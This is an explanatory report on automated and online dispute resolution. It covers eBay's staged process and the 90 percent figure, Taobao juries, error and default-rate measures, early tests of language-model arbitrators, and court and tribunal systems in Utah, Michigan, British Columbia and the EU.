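# Automated Dispute Resolution: What Deployed Systems Show About AI Arbitrators

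## What is automated dispute resolution, and how can one tell whether it works?

Automated dispute resolution is the use of software to settle, or help settle, disagreements that would otherwise go to a customer service desk, an arbitrator or a court. It is part of a wider field called online dispute resolution (ODR), which covers settling disputes online, with or without a human decision-maker. ODR dates from the 1990s and has mostly handled small disputes between strangers, such as those over a parcel that never arrived or a winning bidder who never paid.

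In 2016, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model rules for cross-border commerce, adopted non-binding notes on online dispute resolution (ODR). The notes' definition, quoted in Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The UNCITRAL Technical Notes on Online Dispute Resolution*, covers any mechanism for resolving disputes by electronic communication, from ombudsmen and complaints boards to arbitration. This includes both a human arbitrator who works by email and a program that closes tens of millions of cases a year without anyone reading them. Anyone who wants to learn from an ODR system therefore has to ask who or what decided its cases.

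Who runs the system also matters. UNCITRAL's *Submission from the Inclusive Global Legal Innovation Platform on Online Dispute Resolution* (2026), by an expert group that Hong Kong's Department of Justice set up, distinguishes three kinds of system: platforms built only for resolving disputes, complaint systems inside a marketplace or social network, and the case-management software of conventional arbitration bodies. Several of the largest data sets come from marketplaces. The experts observed that marketplace operators usually take an active part in the process, which raises doubts about their independence, and that most outcomes are not legally binding.

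### One $50 dispute in three stages

In negotiation, the two parties look for a settlement themselves. In mediation, a neutral outsider helps them and may suggest terms but cannot impose any. In adjudication, an outside person, crowd or program, called the adjudicator, decides a dispute the parties have not settled themselves. Arbitration is a private form of adjudication in which the parties agree to accept the arbitrator's ruling, called an award, and courts will usually enforce it.

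Suppose a buyer pays $50 for a desk lamp that the seller described as new, and the lamp arrives with a cracked base. *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process* (Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel, 2014) describes eBay rules that gave buyers 30 days from delivery to raise a problem. Buyers began by entering on the site what was wrong and what they wanted. This buyer chooses "not as described" and asks for a full refund. The seller blames the courier and offers $15.

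They exchange messages through the platform, which UNCITRAL drafters in 2012 called assisted negotiation. The drafters also described automated negotiation, in which each side submits an offer, usually a sum of money. If the buyer would privately accept $25 and the seller would privately pay $30, software that compares the two figures can find a deal that the two sides might have missed by haggling. In this dispute, however, their figures do not overlap.

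A mediator could now step in. UNCITRAL's *Online dispute resolution for cross-border electronic commerce transactions* (2015), a draft of the notes by Colombia and the United States, recommends appointing such a "neutral" only when a case reaches this stage, and only one per case, to save money. The neutral need not be a lawyer. In this case, the mediator looks at photographs of the lamp and its box and proposes that the buyer keep the lamp and take $30 back. The seller agrees but the buyer refuses, so the mediation fails.

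eBay's basic process went from negotiation to adjudication, with no mediator. If three business days of messages brought no settlement, the buyer could pass the case to eBay's staff, who promised an answer within 48 hours. A buyer who won got back the price and the original postage, but never more. If a lamp's bad wiring had also burned the buyer's desk, the buyer would have had to go to court to recover the cost of the desk.

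The price of the lamp explains much of this design. In *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, Colin Rule (2017) recalled that eBay's dispute team considered filing fees but saw at once that few people will pay $30 to resolve a $50 dispute. Rule, who joined eBay in 2003 as its first full-time employee for dispute resolution, describes the solution as a staircase. This report calls it a staged process, which moves a dispute from diagnosis to negotiation to decision so that fewer cases reach each later and more expensive stage.

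The last stage also raises difficult legal questions. UNCITRAL's working group spent six years on the subject without agreeing on whether the final decision should bind the parties, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog. Countries differ over whether a consumer can validly agree to arbitration before a dispute arises, and the European Union restricts such agreements. UNCITRAL's 2016 notes do not specify the nature of the final stage.

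### From email to language models

People did all the work in the first ODR projects, which Ethan Katsh of the University of Massachusetts dates to 1996. In March 1999 eBay put a link to Katsh's service on its website, and about 200 disputes arrived within two weeks. One person handled them by email, and Katsh recalls in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *The Evolution of ODR (video extract)* that the team ended the experiment early because the load was overwhelming. The pilot grew into SquareTrade, a company whose mediators resolved several million eBay disputes over user ratings. But an outside firm could not deal with many of the other disputes, and in 2003 eBay took the work in-house. Taobao, Alibaba Group's Chinese marketplace, opened its volunteer juries in December 2012. According to *How Taobao Is Crowdsourcing Justice in Online Shopping Disputes*, published on Alibaba's own news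 site, Alizila, the juries first heard merchants who contested Taobao's penalties, took on buyers' complaints in June 2013, and no longer handle customer disputes. The European Union ran a public ODR platform for consumers from 2016 until March 2025, when it closed partly because too few people used it. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, gave social media users the right to take a platform's moderation decisions to independent appeal bodies. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division, the AAA-ICDR (2025), opened an "AI arbitrator" for some construction disputes.

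### Who or what decides

Five kinds of adjudicator, with different amounts of automation, could rule on the cracked lamp.

A system with **fixed rules** checks facts that a program can read directly, such as whether the seller entered a tracking number or whether the other side answered in time. eBay handled unpaid auction items this way, with people involved only in some appeals. Anyone who knows the rule can check whether the program applied it correctly. But such a rule is little help in the lamp dispute, because the database doesn't record whether the base was already cracked when the seller packed it.

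**Trained classifiers** are statistical models that engineers fit to past cases. The model gives each new case a score, such as the probability that a refund claim is genuine. The system automatically refunds claims that score above a threshold set by the operator and sends the rest to staff. The criterion comes from earlier decisions and nobody writes it down, so if earlier reviewers were too lenient with sellers, the classifier will tend to be too.

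Some dispute resolution systems use software to organise a crowd of human judges. On Taobao, the software found 31 volunteers, showed them the evidence and counted their votes, and a simple majority decided the dispute.

In some systems, a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, reads the case file and drafts a decision for a human. With the AI arbitrator, the parties first check the model's account of what they submitted. A human arbitrator then revises the draft if necessary and authorises the award. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and Girish K., 2025) tested a similar division of labour on car insurance and domain-name disputes. To help a human judge, models named the stronger party, accepted or rejected each demand, and rated each argument as strong or weak. How much the human decides depends on how closely they read. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*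 reports a Canadian decision that set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI.

**A model that decides alone.** A language model judge reads both claims, and its answer is the ruling.

Real systems mix these, and headline figures can hide this. ABA Journal's 2015 article *Tax boards use an online system to resolve disputes* reported that 90 percent of eBay disputes were resolved "through the software alone." That figure counts all cases that closed without staff, not just those the software decided, and presumably buyer and seller settled many of them between themselves by message.

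### Five measures and ten invented cases

A default decision goes against a party because it did not respond or supply evidence. For example, an eBay buyer who ignored a report of an unpaid item for seven days could get a strike on their account, even if the report was mistaken. Designers can treat silence differently. Under the 2015 draft of the UNCITRAL notes, a party's failure to take part ends the negotiation stage, and the case can go on to a neutral third party.

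The other measures are shares with different denominators. The appeal rate is the share of all decisions that a party challenges. The overturn rate is the share of challenged decisions that the reviewer reverses. The error rate is the share of all decisions that are wrong, whether or not anyone challenges them. The compliance rate is the share of decisions that are carried out. For this rate, the table uses the decision as it stands after any appeal.

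| Case | First decision | Was it right? | Challenged? | Reversed? | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Default against a silent seller | No, the parcel had arrived | No | – | Yes |
| 2 | Default against a silent seller | Yes | No | – | Yes |
| 3 | Default against a buyer who sent no photographs | No, the item was broken | No | – | Yes |
| 4 | Buyer wins on the evidence | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
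| 5 | Seller wins on the evidence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Seller wins on the evidence | No | No | – | Yes |
| 7 | Buyer wins on the evidence | Yes | No | – | No, the seller never pays |
| 8 | Buyer wins on the evidence | Yes | No | – | Yes |
| 9 | Seller wins on the evidence | Yes | No | – | Yes |
| 10 | Seller wins on the evidence | Yes | No | – | Yes |

Three of the ten are default decisions. The appeal rate is 20 percent (two of ten), the overturn rate 50 percent (one of two appeals), the error rate 40 percent (four of ten) and the compliance rate 90 percent (nine of ten). An operator could truthfully say that nine in ten decisions stood, and a critic that half of the decisions checked were wrong, but neither figure is the error rate. Three of the four wrong decisions were never corrected, and two of those three were defaults against people who may not have been paying attention.

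The operator of a real system can fill in every column except "Was it right?". To estimate the error rate, someone has to take a random sample of decisions, including unchallenged ones, and decide them again more carefully, preferably without knowing the first result. Even then, "wrong" means only that a more careful reviewer disagreed. If a lamp could have cracked in the seller's hands or in the courier's van, there may not be enough evidence to tell which.

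The measures that operators can compute also depend heavily on each platform's rules. eBay automatically granted every buyer's first appeal against an unpaid-item strike, and Rule puts first appeals at 98 percent of the total. The overturn rate was therefore at least 98 percent regardless of the merits, so it is almost no guide to how many strikes were mistaken. Compliance rates have a similar weakness. Taobao took refunds from a deposit that every seller had to pay, so buyers were refunded even if the losing seller refused. A high compliance rate there would be evidence that the deposits worked, but not that sellers thought the rulings were fair.

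### What data exist

Outcome data are plentiful for disputes decided by fixed rules, crowds or human reviewers. By 2014 eBay was handling more than 60 million disputes a year. Kwan, Yang and Zhang's data set covers more than 630,000 Taobao cases over twenty months, in which about 155,500 jurors cast over 6.2 million votes.

Much of this material comes from the companies themselves, though, and some of the figures are inconsistent. In 2014 Del Duca, Rule and colleagues wrote that eBay's unpaid-item process needed tens of thousands of human interventions a year; in 2017 Rule put manual appeals at a few thousand. Alizila, Alibaba's news site, reported in one article that Taobao juries handled 238,000 shopping disputes in thirteen months, but in another, *Alibaba Allows Users To Play Judge In E-Commerce Disputes*, it gave more than 340,000 cases for a single year of testing. The two figures may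 cover different kinds of case, but neither article explains the difference. The expert group that reported to UNCITRAL in 2026 wants platforms to make their systems auditable and publish anonymised statistics on outcomes. These could give outsiders the appeal and overturn rates, but calculating an error rate would still require access to the case files.

There is little data on language models that resolve disputes. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's review, reports that as of March 2026 the AAA's system had not issued its first award. Research on models that decide alone has relied on experiments. *CyberJurors* (2026) tests simulated juries of language models on a benchmark of shopping disputes, where they did substantially better than single models and earlier court simulators. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) tests models on disputed bets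 from the prediction market Polymarket, which holders of a digital token called UMA had already settled by vote. Models with controlled access to public information agreed closely with the final results.

That result is promising, but it measures agreement with the previous adjudicator. Where the token holders got a case wrong, a model that matched them was wrong too. Because the token holders had already voted, no losing party could appeal the model's answer, and nobody had a reason to tailor evidence to the model.

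## How does a marketplace settle millions of disputes with few human judges?

According to Rule, eBay's buyers and sellers had 60 million or more disputes a year, though only about 1 percent of purchases led to one. The disputes could concern a $5 magazine or a $50,000 car, and the average amount was $100. Rule writes that even 1,000 skilled mediators could not have handled them all. Each mediator would have had to close 60,000 cases a year, or about 240 every working day.

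Rule is the best-placed source on this system, but he has a professional interest in online dispute resolution. He ran dispute resolution at eBay and PayPal, which eBay bought in 2002, until 2011. He then co-founded Modria, which sold dispute systems, and was its chairman when he wrote his 2017 account. By 2019 he was working with courts as a vice president of the software company Tyler Technologies, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Moves From E-Commerce to the Courts* (2019). He now heads ODR.com, a subsidiary of the American Arbitration Association, according to Legal Talk Network's *Colin Rule*. Many of his figures come from his own notes on internal eBay data, which outsiders cannot check.

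Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. If 60 million disputes came from 1 percent of purchases, there would be 6 billion purchases a year. But in *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads*, a set of slides from his time at eBay, Rule (2010) put the number of listings at just "more than" 1 billion a year. Both figures could be right, since one listing can sell many copies of an item and unpaid auction bids may count as disputes but not as purchases, but Rule does not explain how he counted. The 60 million figure is also old. *Conflict (and Dispute Resolution) Is a Growth Industry* (Snurb, 2009) reported Ethan Katsh telling a conference that eBay had handled some 40 million disputes in the previous year. The 60 million figure appeared less than two years later, in Rule's 2010 slides, so it is safest to treat it as a figure for about 2010.

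### Diagnosis, negotiation, decision

eBay's staged process could start before anyone had complained. The company was in touch with both sides from the moment of purchase, so it could calm a buyer who began to worry after three or four days by pointing out that parcels from that seller's area took seven days on average. If the buyer still wanted to complain, a series of questions narrowed down the problem. Most complaints about items were either that nothing had arrived or that the item was not as described. Further questions established how the seller had shipped it, or whether it was broken, counterfeit or just the wrong colour. The same questions stopped claims that eBay's guarantee did not cover, Del Duca and colleagues explain, such as those from buyers who had simply changed their minds.

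Buyer and seller then exchanged messages. Either could move the case to the next stage without the other's consent, which mattered because a seller accused of sending a faulty item already had the money and could gain by stalling. Rule's team therefore rejected a process that only helped the parties talk, since it would have left the hardest cases open.

At the last stage, eBay or PayPal decided the dispute. Staff did much of this work, but algorithms decided some cases that met specific criteria, as eBay confirmed in a statement printed in *Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes* (2015), a report on ChannelX, a trade news site for online sellers. eBay said the algorithms followed the same process as a customer service agent and would reach the same outcome, but it gave no figures. ChannelX observed that a person who has to follow inflexible rules is little better than a machine anyway.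 If eBay was right that the outcomes matched, one reason may be that its agents had little discretion.

The stages and time limits are much the same in 2026. According to eBay's *Help a buyer with an item they didn't receive*, either side can still ask eBay to step in after three business days, and the loser has 30 days to appeal with new information.

### Why buyers filled in forms and sellers wrote first

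eBay kept every message, and from these records Rule's team concluded that the first one usually set the tone. Threads that began badly rarely recovered. This was a problem because the buyer, who opened the case, was usually the angry party and had little to lose by being rude. Sellers had more reason for restraint, since a bad public rating could drive away customers.

The team therefore had buyers start by choosing reasons from detailed forms instead of writing in an open text box. The software turned these choices into an opening message that described the problem without threats or insults. The seller then wrote the first free-text message.

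Rule gives no figures for how many more disputes settled as a result. The angriest buyers may also have had the worst problems or the least helpful sellers, in which case a politer opening would have changed less than it appears from the messages. Forms also work poorly for complaints their designers did not foresee. eBay's UK form for missing items now includes a step where buyers can enter additional information.

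The team also renamed its dispute processes. "Fraud alerts" became "item not received" disputes. The "non-paying bidder" process, which users called the "deadbeat bidder" process, became "unpaid item", because a bidder can have a good reason not to pay, for example if the seller raises the shipping price after the auction. Professional mediators' terms also confused people in tests, who mixed up "mediation" with "meditation" and associated "resolution" with New Year's Day.

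### Replacing hard questions with easy ones

Forms sort cases but do not decide them. To decide them cheaply, eBay relies on fixed rules wherever it can.

Take a missing parcel. Nobody at eBay can see whether the buyer has it, but the carrier's records are available. Under the Australian version of eBay's *Seller protections*, which the company updated in October 2026, a seller who uploaded valid tracking does not have to refund the buyer if those records meet certain conditions:

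- the carrier is one that eBay's systems connect to, and it scanned the parcel before the latest estimated delivery date;
- the parcel's status is "delivered" or "attempted delivery", with a date;
- the address matches the order at least as far as the suburb or postcode;
- for orders of AU$750 or more, there is a signature.

A program can check all of this. But a $50 parcel left on the wrong doorstep in the right postcode would also pass these checks, and the buyer would lose the dispute.

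Tracking does not help with the cracked lamp. Here eBay puts most of the risk on the seller. eBay's *Manage returns, missing items and refunds for sellers* requires sellers to refund or replace an item that arrived damaged and pay the return postage, even if they do not normally accept returns. eBay may accept the return automatically for the seller. The buyer posts the lamp back and gets the $50, and usually nobody has to work out whether the seller or the courier broke it. A dispute over whether the buyer broke it is harder to avoid, and a seller who appeals must supply new evidence, such as photographs showing that nothing is wrong with the item.

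eBay sometimes settles a dispute by paying for the refund itself. In 2009 it said that there would be cases where both sides were right, and that it might cover the refund in those cases (ChannelX, 2009). In Australia it now covers missing orders of up to AU$750 if the seller bought the postage label through eBay and sent the parcel on time. A court has to find for one side or the other, but a marketplace that earns money from its sales can treat some doubtful cases as a business expense. For a $100 dispute, this may well be cheaper than an investigation.

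Other cases end when someone misses a deadline. eBay warns on its Canadian site that a seller who does not respond may lose by default and have to reimburse the company. In September 2020 eBay cut the time for that response from eight calendar days to three business days, according to ChannelX's *3rd September eBay Money Back Guarantee policy changes* (2020). An occasional seller who goes away for a week could now miss the whole period, though ChannelX thought the change should not trouble sellers. eBay also closes a buyer's request after 21 business days without activity. Since May 2026 buyers of coins and bullion have had only three days to report a problem if the seller does not offer returns, according to Morton's *eBay Shortens Money Back Guarantee For Coins & Bullion To 3 Days* (2026).

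### Unpaid items: a process with no human third party

Tens of millions of eBay cases a year involved winning bidders who never paid, according to Del Duca and colleagues. eBay charged the seller a fee, usually no more than 1 or 2 percent of the price, as soon as an auction closed, whether or not the buyer paid. To get the fee back, sellers had to go through a process that they found onerous and full of hidden deadlines. Rule recalls that in 2003 these disputes caused more frustration than any other kind. Yet sellers had usually lost only the fee, because eBay told them not to ship anything before payment.

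In the process Rule's team built, the seller reported an unpaid item by entering its number. eBay notified the buyer, who had seven days to choose one of three answers: they had already paid, they would like to pay now, or they did not want to pay. The two could then exchange messages. If they agreed to cancel the sale, the seller got the fee back. If the buyer did not answer, or the seller was not satisfied with the answer, the seller could end the discussion and give the buyer a strike.

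eBay originally expelled buyers who received three strikes. Professional buyers objected that they were more likely to reach three because they made far more purchases than other people. eBay then changed the rule to suspend buyers who received too many strikes in too short a time.

The software kept time, passed on messages and counted strikes, but it did not judge who was right, and no human third party took part. The seller, who was one of the two parties to the dispute, decided whether to issue a strike. This was tolerable because one strike did a buyer little harm and eBay automatically granted first appeals. Letting the seller decide in the same way whether to refund $100 would be much harder to defend.

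eBay has since replaced this process. From April 2021, eBay's *New cancel function for unpaid items* (2021) told British sellers, they would no longer file a case. eBay would send the reminders, and after five days the seller could cancel the order, or have the site cancel it automatically, and get the applicable fees back. In Australia the period is now four days, under eBay's *Unpaid item policy*. The cancellation goes on the buyer's record, and a buyer with too many may face limits on buying. Buyers can appeal in some circumstances. A seller who cancels for non-payment when the buyer did pay may lose fee credits or face suspension.

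### Preventing disputes before the sale

Many eBay users disagreed about returns, most often about who should pay for return shipping. Rule's team concluded that the best place to deal with this was the sellers' listing form. They added fields for the return deadline, how the seller would give refunds and who would pay for return shipping. They also made these terms more prominent to buyers. In the next quarter, disputes about returns fell by almost 30 percent.

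Rule's account gives a clearer figure for this change than for any other, and the mechanism is plausible, since a buyer who has read the terms has less to argue about. But the figure comes from a before-and-after comparison of internal data. Rule mentions no control group, and the time of year or a change in what people were buying could explain part of the fall. eBay also collected better terms and displayed them more prominently at the same time, so the figure does not show how much each change contributed.

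More recently, eBay has tried to prevent unpaid items by taking payment earlier. When a buyer accepts a seller's offer, others can now still buy the item until that buyer pays. In some auctions, according to eBay's *Changes that'll help you easily go from sold to paid*, people must register a payment method before they bid. The winner has an hour to change the details, and then eBay charges them automatically. eBay told sellers to expect fewer unpaid items but did not give an estimate. According to *eBay August 2026 Seller News* (Morton, 2026), winning bidders have been unable to request cancellation since April 2026, and in August eBay announced warnings and bidding restrictions for people who do not pay.

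### Control of the money

When a buyer reports a problem, eBay may put a hold on the money from the sale. If eBay decides for the buyer, it issues the refund itself and then seeks reimbursement from the seller, so the buyer does not have to chase the seller for payment, as the winner of a court case might. The decision also counts against the seller's performance rating, which gives sellers a reason to settle before eBay steps in.

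In Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6195491*, a 2026 decision from the British service that rules on disputes with financial firms, a seller called Miss C had lost a claim under eBay's guarantee. eBay refunded the buyer from her balance, but the buyer did not send the item back, so Miss C lost both the item and the money. She said that eBay had told her she could appeal and then that she could not. The ombudsman accepted that she had suffered a loss but could not review the decision that caused it, because the marketplace, which decides the claims, is not a regulated business. eBay's payments company is regulated, but it had only held the money, which the ombudsman thought was fair.

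The ombudsman reached the same limit in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5849186*. A seller had lost money over a trailer. The ombudsman agreed that the trailer seemed to be a vehicle and therefore outside the guarantee, but the marketplace had made that decision too. These individual complaints show that a marketplace that controls payments can enforce a doubtful decision as effectively as a sound one, but they cannot show how often eBay gets a case wrong.

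A marketplace can also hold a seller's money before any dispute arises. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's 2025 decision *DRN-5315072*, eBay kept a seller's money for about 30 days although the buyer had already left positive feedback. The seller needed the money to repair the car he used for work. He had sold nothing for over a year, and the item was an electronic device, which might develop a fault later. The ombudsman found the hold reasonable.

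eBay does not control every route to a refund. A buyer can instead dispute the payment with a bank, a card company or PayPal, and that institution then decides, while eBay may hold the disputed amount for up to 90 days. In June 2026 eBay announced a tool that writes sellers' replies in these disputes with AI, but published little detail about it, according to Steiner (2026), in *eBay June Seller Update Impacts Coins, Trading Cards, Payment Disputes*. The tool helps one side argue its case and has no part in the decision.

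### Where the 90 percent figure comes from

The claim that software alone resolved 90 percent of eBay's disputes, which ABA Journal repeated in 2015, goes back at least to Rule's slides of November 2010. One slide reads "90% resolved entirely by software", followed by "Majority of cases resolved amicably". Rule gave no breakdown and did not explain how eBay had measured the figure. Later versions used stronger wording. *A People's Court For Cyber Disputes*, a trade press article from PYMNTS, describes 90 percent of cases as "handled without the involvement of a human".

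The share of cases closed without staff may also differ widely between kinds of dispute. Suppose that 30 million of the 60 million cases were unpaid items and that practically all of those closed without staff. To reach 90 percent overall, 24 million of the other 30 million, or 80 percent, must also have closed without staff. If 40 million were unpaid items, the share for the remaining disputes would be 70 percent. eBay has not published the split and says only, on its current help page for buyers, that "most cases" end without its stepping in. Even if the 90 percent figure is exactly right, it left 6 million cases a year for eBay's staff, or more than 16,000 a day.

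## What happened when courts and governments moved small disputes online?

American courts began to copy the marketplaces in the second half of the 2010s. The Markup's *Can Chatrooms Replace Courtrooms?* (2022) found more than 80 courts that had used online dispute resolution since 2016. Most had bought their software from one of two companies, one of which sold Rule's Modria.

In *NCSC's evaluation shows potential for Utah's ODR project* (2020), the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that does research and training for courts, made the case for copying eBay. It repeated the familiar 60 million and 90 percent figures and asked, "If it works for eBay, Amazon and Walmart, why not the courts?"

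One reason is that eBay could take a refund out of the seller's account, which a court cannot do. Another is that both sides of an eBay dispute had already used the site to trade. Rule made this second point to Pew Charitable Trusts in 2019, saying that many people in court cases have no computer or fast connection and that some may not be comfortable explaining themselves in writing.

Many people who face a claim in court never answer it, so every public system needs a rule for what happens when someone doesn't respond. In Utah a party who didn't respond could lose automatically, while in the European Union's system the complaint did not proceed. In all the systems described here, people made the decisions and software handled the forms, messages and deadlines.

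### Utah: silence can lose the case

Default decisions, which courts call default judgments, are normal in debt cases. *The Utah Online Dispute Resolution Platform* (Butler, Mauet and colleagues, University of Arizona, 2020) reports that more than 70 percent of American debt collection lawsuits ended this way over the previous decade. In England and Wales, 94 percent of the 368,000 county court judgments between April and June 2026 were defaults, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court*. Many of these defendants presumably owed the money, but Utah's district courts often entered default judgments without confirming that the claimant had sued the right person for the right amount, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Utah Is Using Data to Drive Debt Litigation Reform* (2022).

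Reformers hoped that moving cases online would lead more defendants to participate. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Offers a New Way to Access Local Courts* (2019) listed lower default rates as a potential benefit. The Utah Supreme Court wrote in *Standing Order No. 13* (2018), which governs Utah's pilot, that it believed the platform would increase participation. The ADR Institute of Canada's list of the pilot's objectives also begins with lower default rates.

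The pilot began in September 2018 in three places. It handled claims of up to $11,000, most of them from payday lenders. A lender filed a claim and had a paper summons delivered to the borrower, who then had 14 days to register on a website. The two could exchange messages there and agree on a payment plan, with help from a human facilitator. If they didn't agree, the case went to a hearing.

Defendants in Utah faced a heavier penalty than claimants for not taking part. According to Utah State Courts' *FAQs ODR*, if a claimant does not register within seven days, the court dismisses the case "without prejudice", so the claimant can file it again. A defendant who neither registers nor asks for an exemption can lose the full amount claimed.

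The National Center for State Courts found that most cases ended five weeks sooner on average. Cases that the parties could not resolve online were less likely to need an in-person hearing, and people often logged in outside court hours. But the Center's announcement did not include default rates, the number of defendants who took part, or a description of the cases behind the five-week comparison.

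Butler and colleagues reported less encouraging results. Only 36 percent of defendants logged in, although 23 people had formally opted out. Court officials told them that half of the cases that both parties joined ended without a settlement or voluntary dismissal. If both figures apply to the same group of cases, only about 18 in every 100 ended in a settlement or voluntary dismissal.

In *Payday Lenders Are Big Winners in Utah's Chatroom Justice Program* (2022), The Markup compared court records from before and after the online pilot began. In West Valley City, the share of cases ending in default rose from about 43 percent in the two years before the pilot to 59 percent in the nearly two and a half years after it began. The Markup calculated that this added 603 default judgments. Almost all of the increase came from cases filed by businesses, mainly payday lenders, where the default rate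 rose from 46 to 62 percent. When individuals sued, about one case in five ended in default both before and after.

In Orem, the only other court with enough data, the default rate fell from 51 to 46 percent, but the records there cover a shorter period and leave out the eleven months before the launch. Neither comparison includes courts that kept the old process, and the pandemic began partway through the later period in both places. We therefore cannot tell from these figures whether the platform caused the rise in West Valley City or the fall in Orem. Still, the default rate can rise after a court moves online, as it did in West Valley City, where the judge who oversees the court acknowledged that the move had not yet reduced defaults.

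The paperwork is plausibly part of the explanation. Samantha Thompson, who had fallen behind on a payday loan, received a five-page packet in September 2021. The warning that she had to register was in the middle of the third page, followed by a case-sensitive web address 55 characters long. The next page gave a different address. She missed the notice, and her $671 debt became a judgment for about $995, which the lender collected from her wages.

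Butler's team had identified this problem a year earlier. They gave the paperwork to eight people in Arizona who resembled typical borrowers and watched them try to reach and use the platform on their own phones while thinking aloud. The participants struggled to get from the summons to the website. A test with eight people is a good way to find flaws in a form, but it can't measure how many real defendants the form kept away.

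The Center's evaluators advised the courts to use these findings before extending the platform statewide, according to the State Justice Institute's *Utah Pilots ODR in Select Courts for Small Claims Caseload*. Yet the courts kept using the old summons until February 2022, more than a year after the platform became available across the state. The new summons has a shorter address, a QR code and a phone number, but it still does not mention the platform until page three.

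### Michigan: a platform for people with tickets and fines

The more favourable evidence comes from Michigan, where people used a platform now called Matterhorn to contact police, prosecutors and judges about matters such as traffic cases. In *Improving Access to Justice in State Courts with Platform Technology* (2017), the law professor J.J. Prescott studied data from half a dozen courts that had adopted the platform and found that cases closed much faster and default rates fell sharply. Courts also received more payments, and got them sooner.

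The article discloses that Prescott co-founded and partly owns the company that sells the platform. The courts also chose to adopt the technology, so they may have been unusually keen to make it work. One of the most striking figures comes from the company, which told ABA Journal that a court in Washtenaw County had cut the time to close a case from between 30 and 60 days to 7.67 days.

If defaults fell in Michigan but rose in West Valley City, the kind of case may explain the difference. A driver with a ticket can gain something by logging in, such as a smaller penalty, and the official on the other side is paid to respond, while a borrower who cannot repay a loan has less to gain. The consequences of not using the website also differed. Utah was the only jurisdiction The Markup examined where failing to register could by itself lead to a default judgment. Elsewhere the online service was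 voluntary, or the case went to an ordinary hearing, so the platform gave people another way to respond and left the existing ones in place.

In a later book chapter on the platform, Prescott wrote that there was no reliable measure of whether outcomes were accurate, and so studied whether outcomes changed and whether defaults became less likely. A fall in defaults is good evidence that more people were heard, but weaker evidence that courts decided more cases correctly.

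### British Columbia: an online tribunal with human members

The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia opened in 2016 as Canada's first online tribunal. It decides small claims of up to C$5,000, condominium ("strata") disputes, and some claims about vehicle accidents and intimate images. Its staged process resembles eBay's. A free questionnaire explains the law, the parties negotiate online, a case manager helps them, and a legally trained tribunal member decides any issues they haven't settled. A court can enforce the decision, but the tribunal does not collect the money.

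The figures below come from Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* and cover disputes that closed in the year to March 2025.

| | Small claims | Condominiums | Vehicle injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes closed | 4,715 | 751 | 980 |
| Settled or withdrawn | 47% | 54% | 91% |
| Default or non-compliance | 22% | 4% | under 1% |
| Final decision | 23% | 35% | 7% |
| Median days to close | 198 | 346 | 394 |

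Most of the remaining cases were outside the tribunal's authority or better suited to another process. "Non-compliance" covers people who broke the tribunal's rules or orders. Across all kinds of claim, there were only 88 non-compliance decisions, compared with 1,009 for failure to respond.

By its own measure, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's default rate for small claims fell from 39 percent in 2018/2019 to 22 percent. The tribunal says it worked to improve response rates, but it has no comparison group and does not separate the effect of that work from changes in the cases it received. The rate may have risen again since. In one month of 2026, the tribunal recorded 190 default and non-compliance decisions among 548 closed small claims, or 35 percent, though a single month could reflect a batch of old files.

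The figures also depend on which claims are counted. Of the 2,125 small claims in which the tribunal imposed a decision in 2024/2025, 49 percent ended in default or non-compliance decisions. The tribunal offers free online responses, case managers and help by phone, yet its members heard from both sides in only about half of the small claims they decided.

The settlement figure is hard to interpret because it includes withdrawals. In the 2026 monthly figures, claimants withdrew 232 small claims, while only 22 are listed as "resolved by agreement". According to the tribunal, many people withdraw after making a deal, though others may give up. The questionnaire figures are also hard to interpret. People used the questionnaire 35,146 times in the year, and only a quarter of those uses led to a claim. The tribunal takes this as a sign that many people solved the problem themselves, but it cannot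 check because use is anonymous.

Although the tribunal operates online, its average time to close a dispute rose from 150 days in 2022/2023 to 277 days two years later, as new cases grew faster than its budget for staff. In 2026, the tribunal's chair, Shelley Lopez, warned in *CRT Wait Times and What You Can Do* that a typical small claim that does not settle can take about two years. The average dispute cost the tribunal C$2,109 in 2024/2025, far more than eBay's staff could have spent on a dispute over a $100 purchase, although small claims generally cost less.

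Few people challenge the tribunal in court. It counted 33 applications for judicial review in 2024/2025, equal to about 2 percent of that year's 1,598 final decisions, but does not report how many succeeded. Two of the four court rulings it chose to summarise went against it, though four selected cases cannot give an overturn rate. In one, the Court of Appeal held that an inflatable hot tub was not "patio furniture". The low number of applications is weak evidence that the tribunal's decisions are accurate, because going to court over a few thousand dollars is a serious step and, according to Wikipedia's *Civil Resolution Tribunal*, the Supreme Court of British Columbia interferes only if a decision is "patently unreasonable".

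### The European Union: silence ends the complaint

The EU's platform was a single website where consumers could complain about online purchases, but it had no power to decide anything. If the trader agreed, the case could go to an approved dispute resolution body, where people handled it.

Only 2 percent of complaints on the platform received a positive reply from the trader, or about 200 a year across the EU, according to Bird & Bird's *The End of the European Online Dispute Resolution Platform*. Kluwer Mediation Blog's *End of an Era* (2025) gives the same figures for cases the platform forwarded to a dispute body. These figures imply about 10,000 complaints a year. Some of the other 9,800 consumers may have settled with the trader directly, so the 2 percent figure doesn't measure how many got their money back, but it does show that the platform rarely achieved its main purpose.

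The platform stopped taking complaints on 20 March 2025 and closed on 20 July. Its performance did not justify the public and private costs of keeping it, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law. The multilingual, Union-wide site was expensive to run, and few consumers or businesses used it.

The University of London's *The End and Next Generation of EU Single Entry ODR Platform* (2025) attributes much of the platform's failure to the lack of a fully integrated dispute-resolution algorithm. An algorithm might have helped parties who were already negotiating, but it would have done little about traders who never replied. An automated decision would have helped in those cases only if the trader had to accept it or the platform could collect the money.

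Researchers will have trouble studying what happened to individual complaints, because the European Union (2024) ordered the deletion of all information about cases on the platform by the day it closed.

### Faster cases do not mean more people took part

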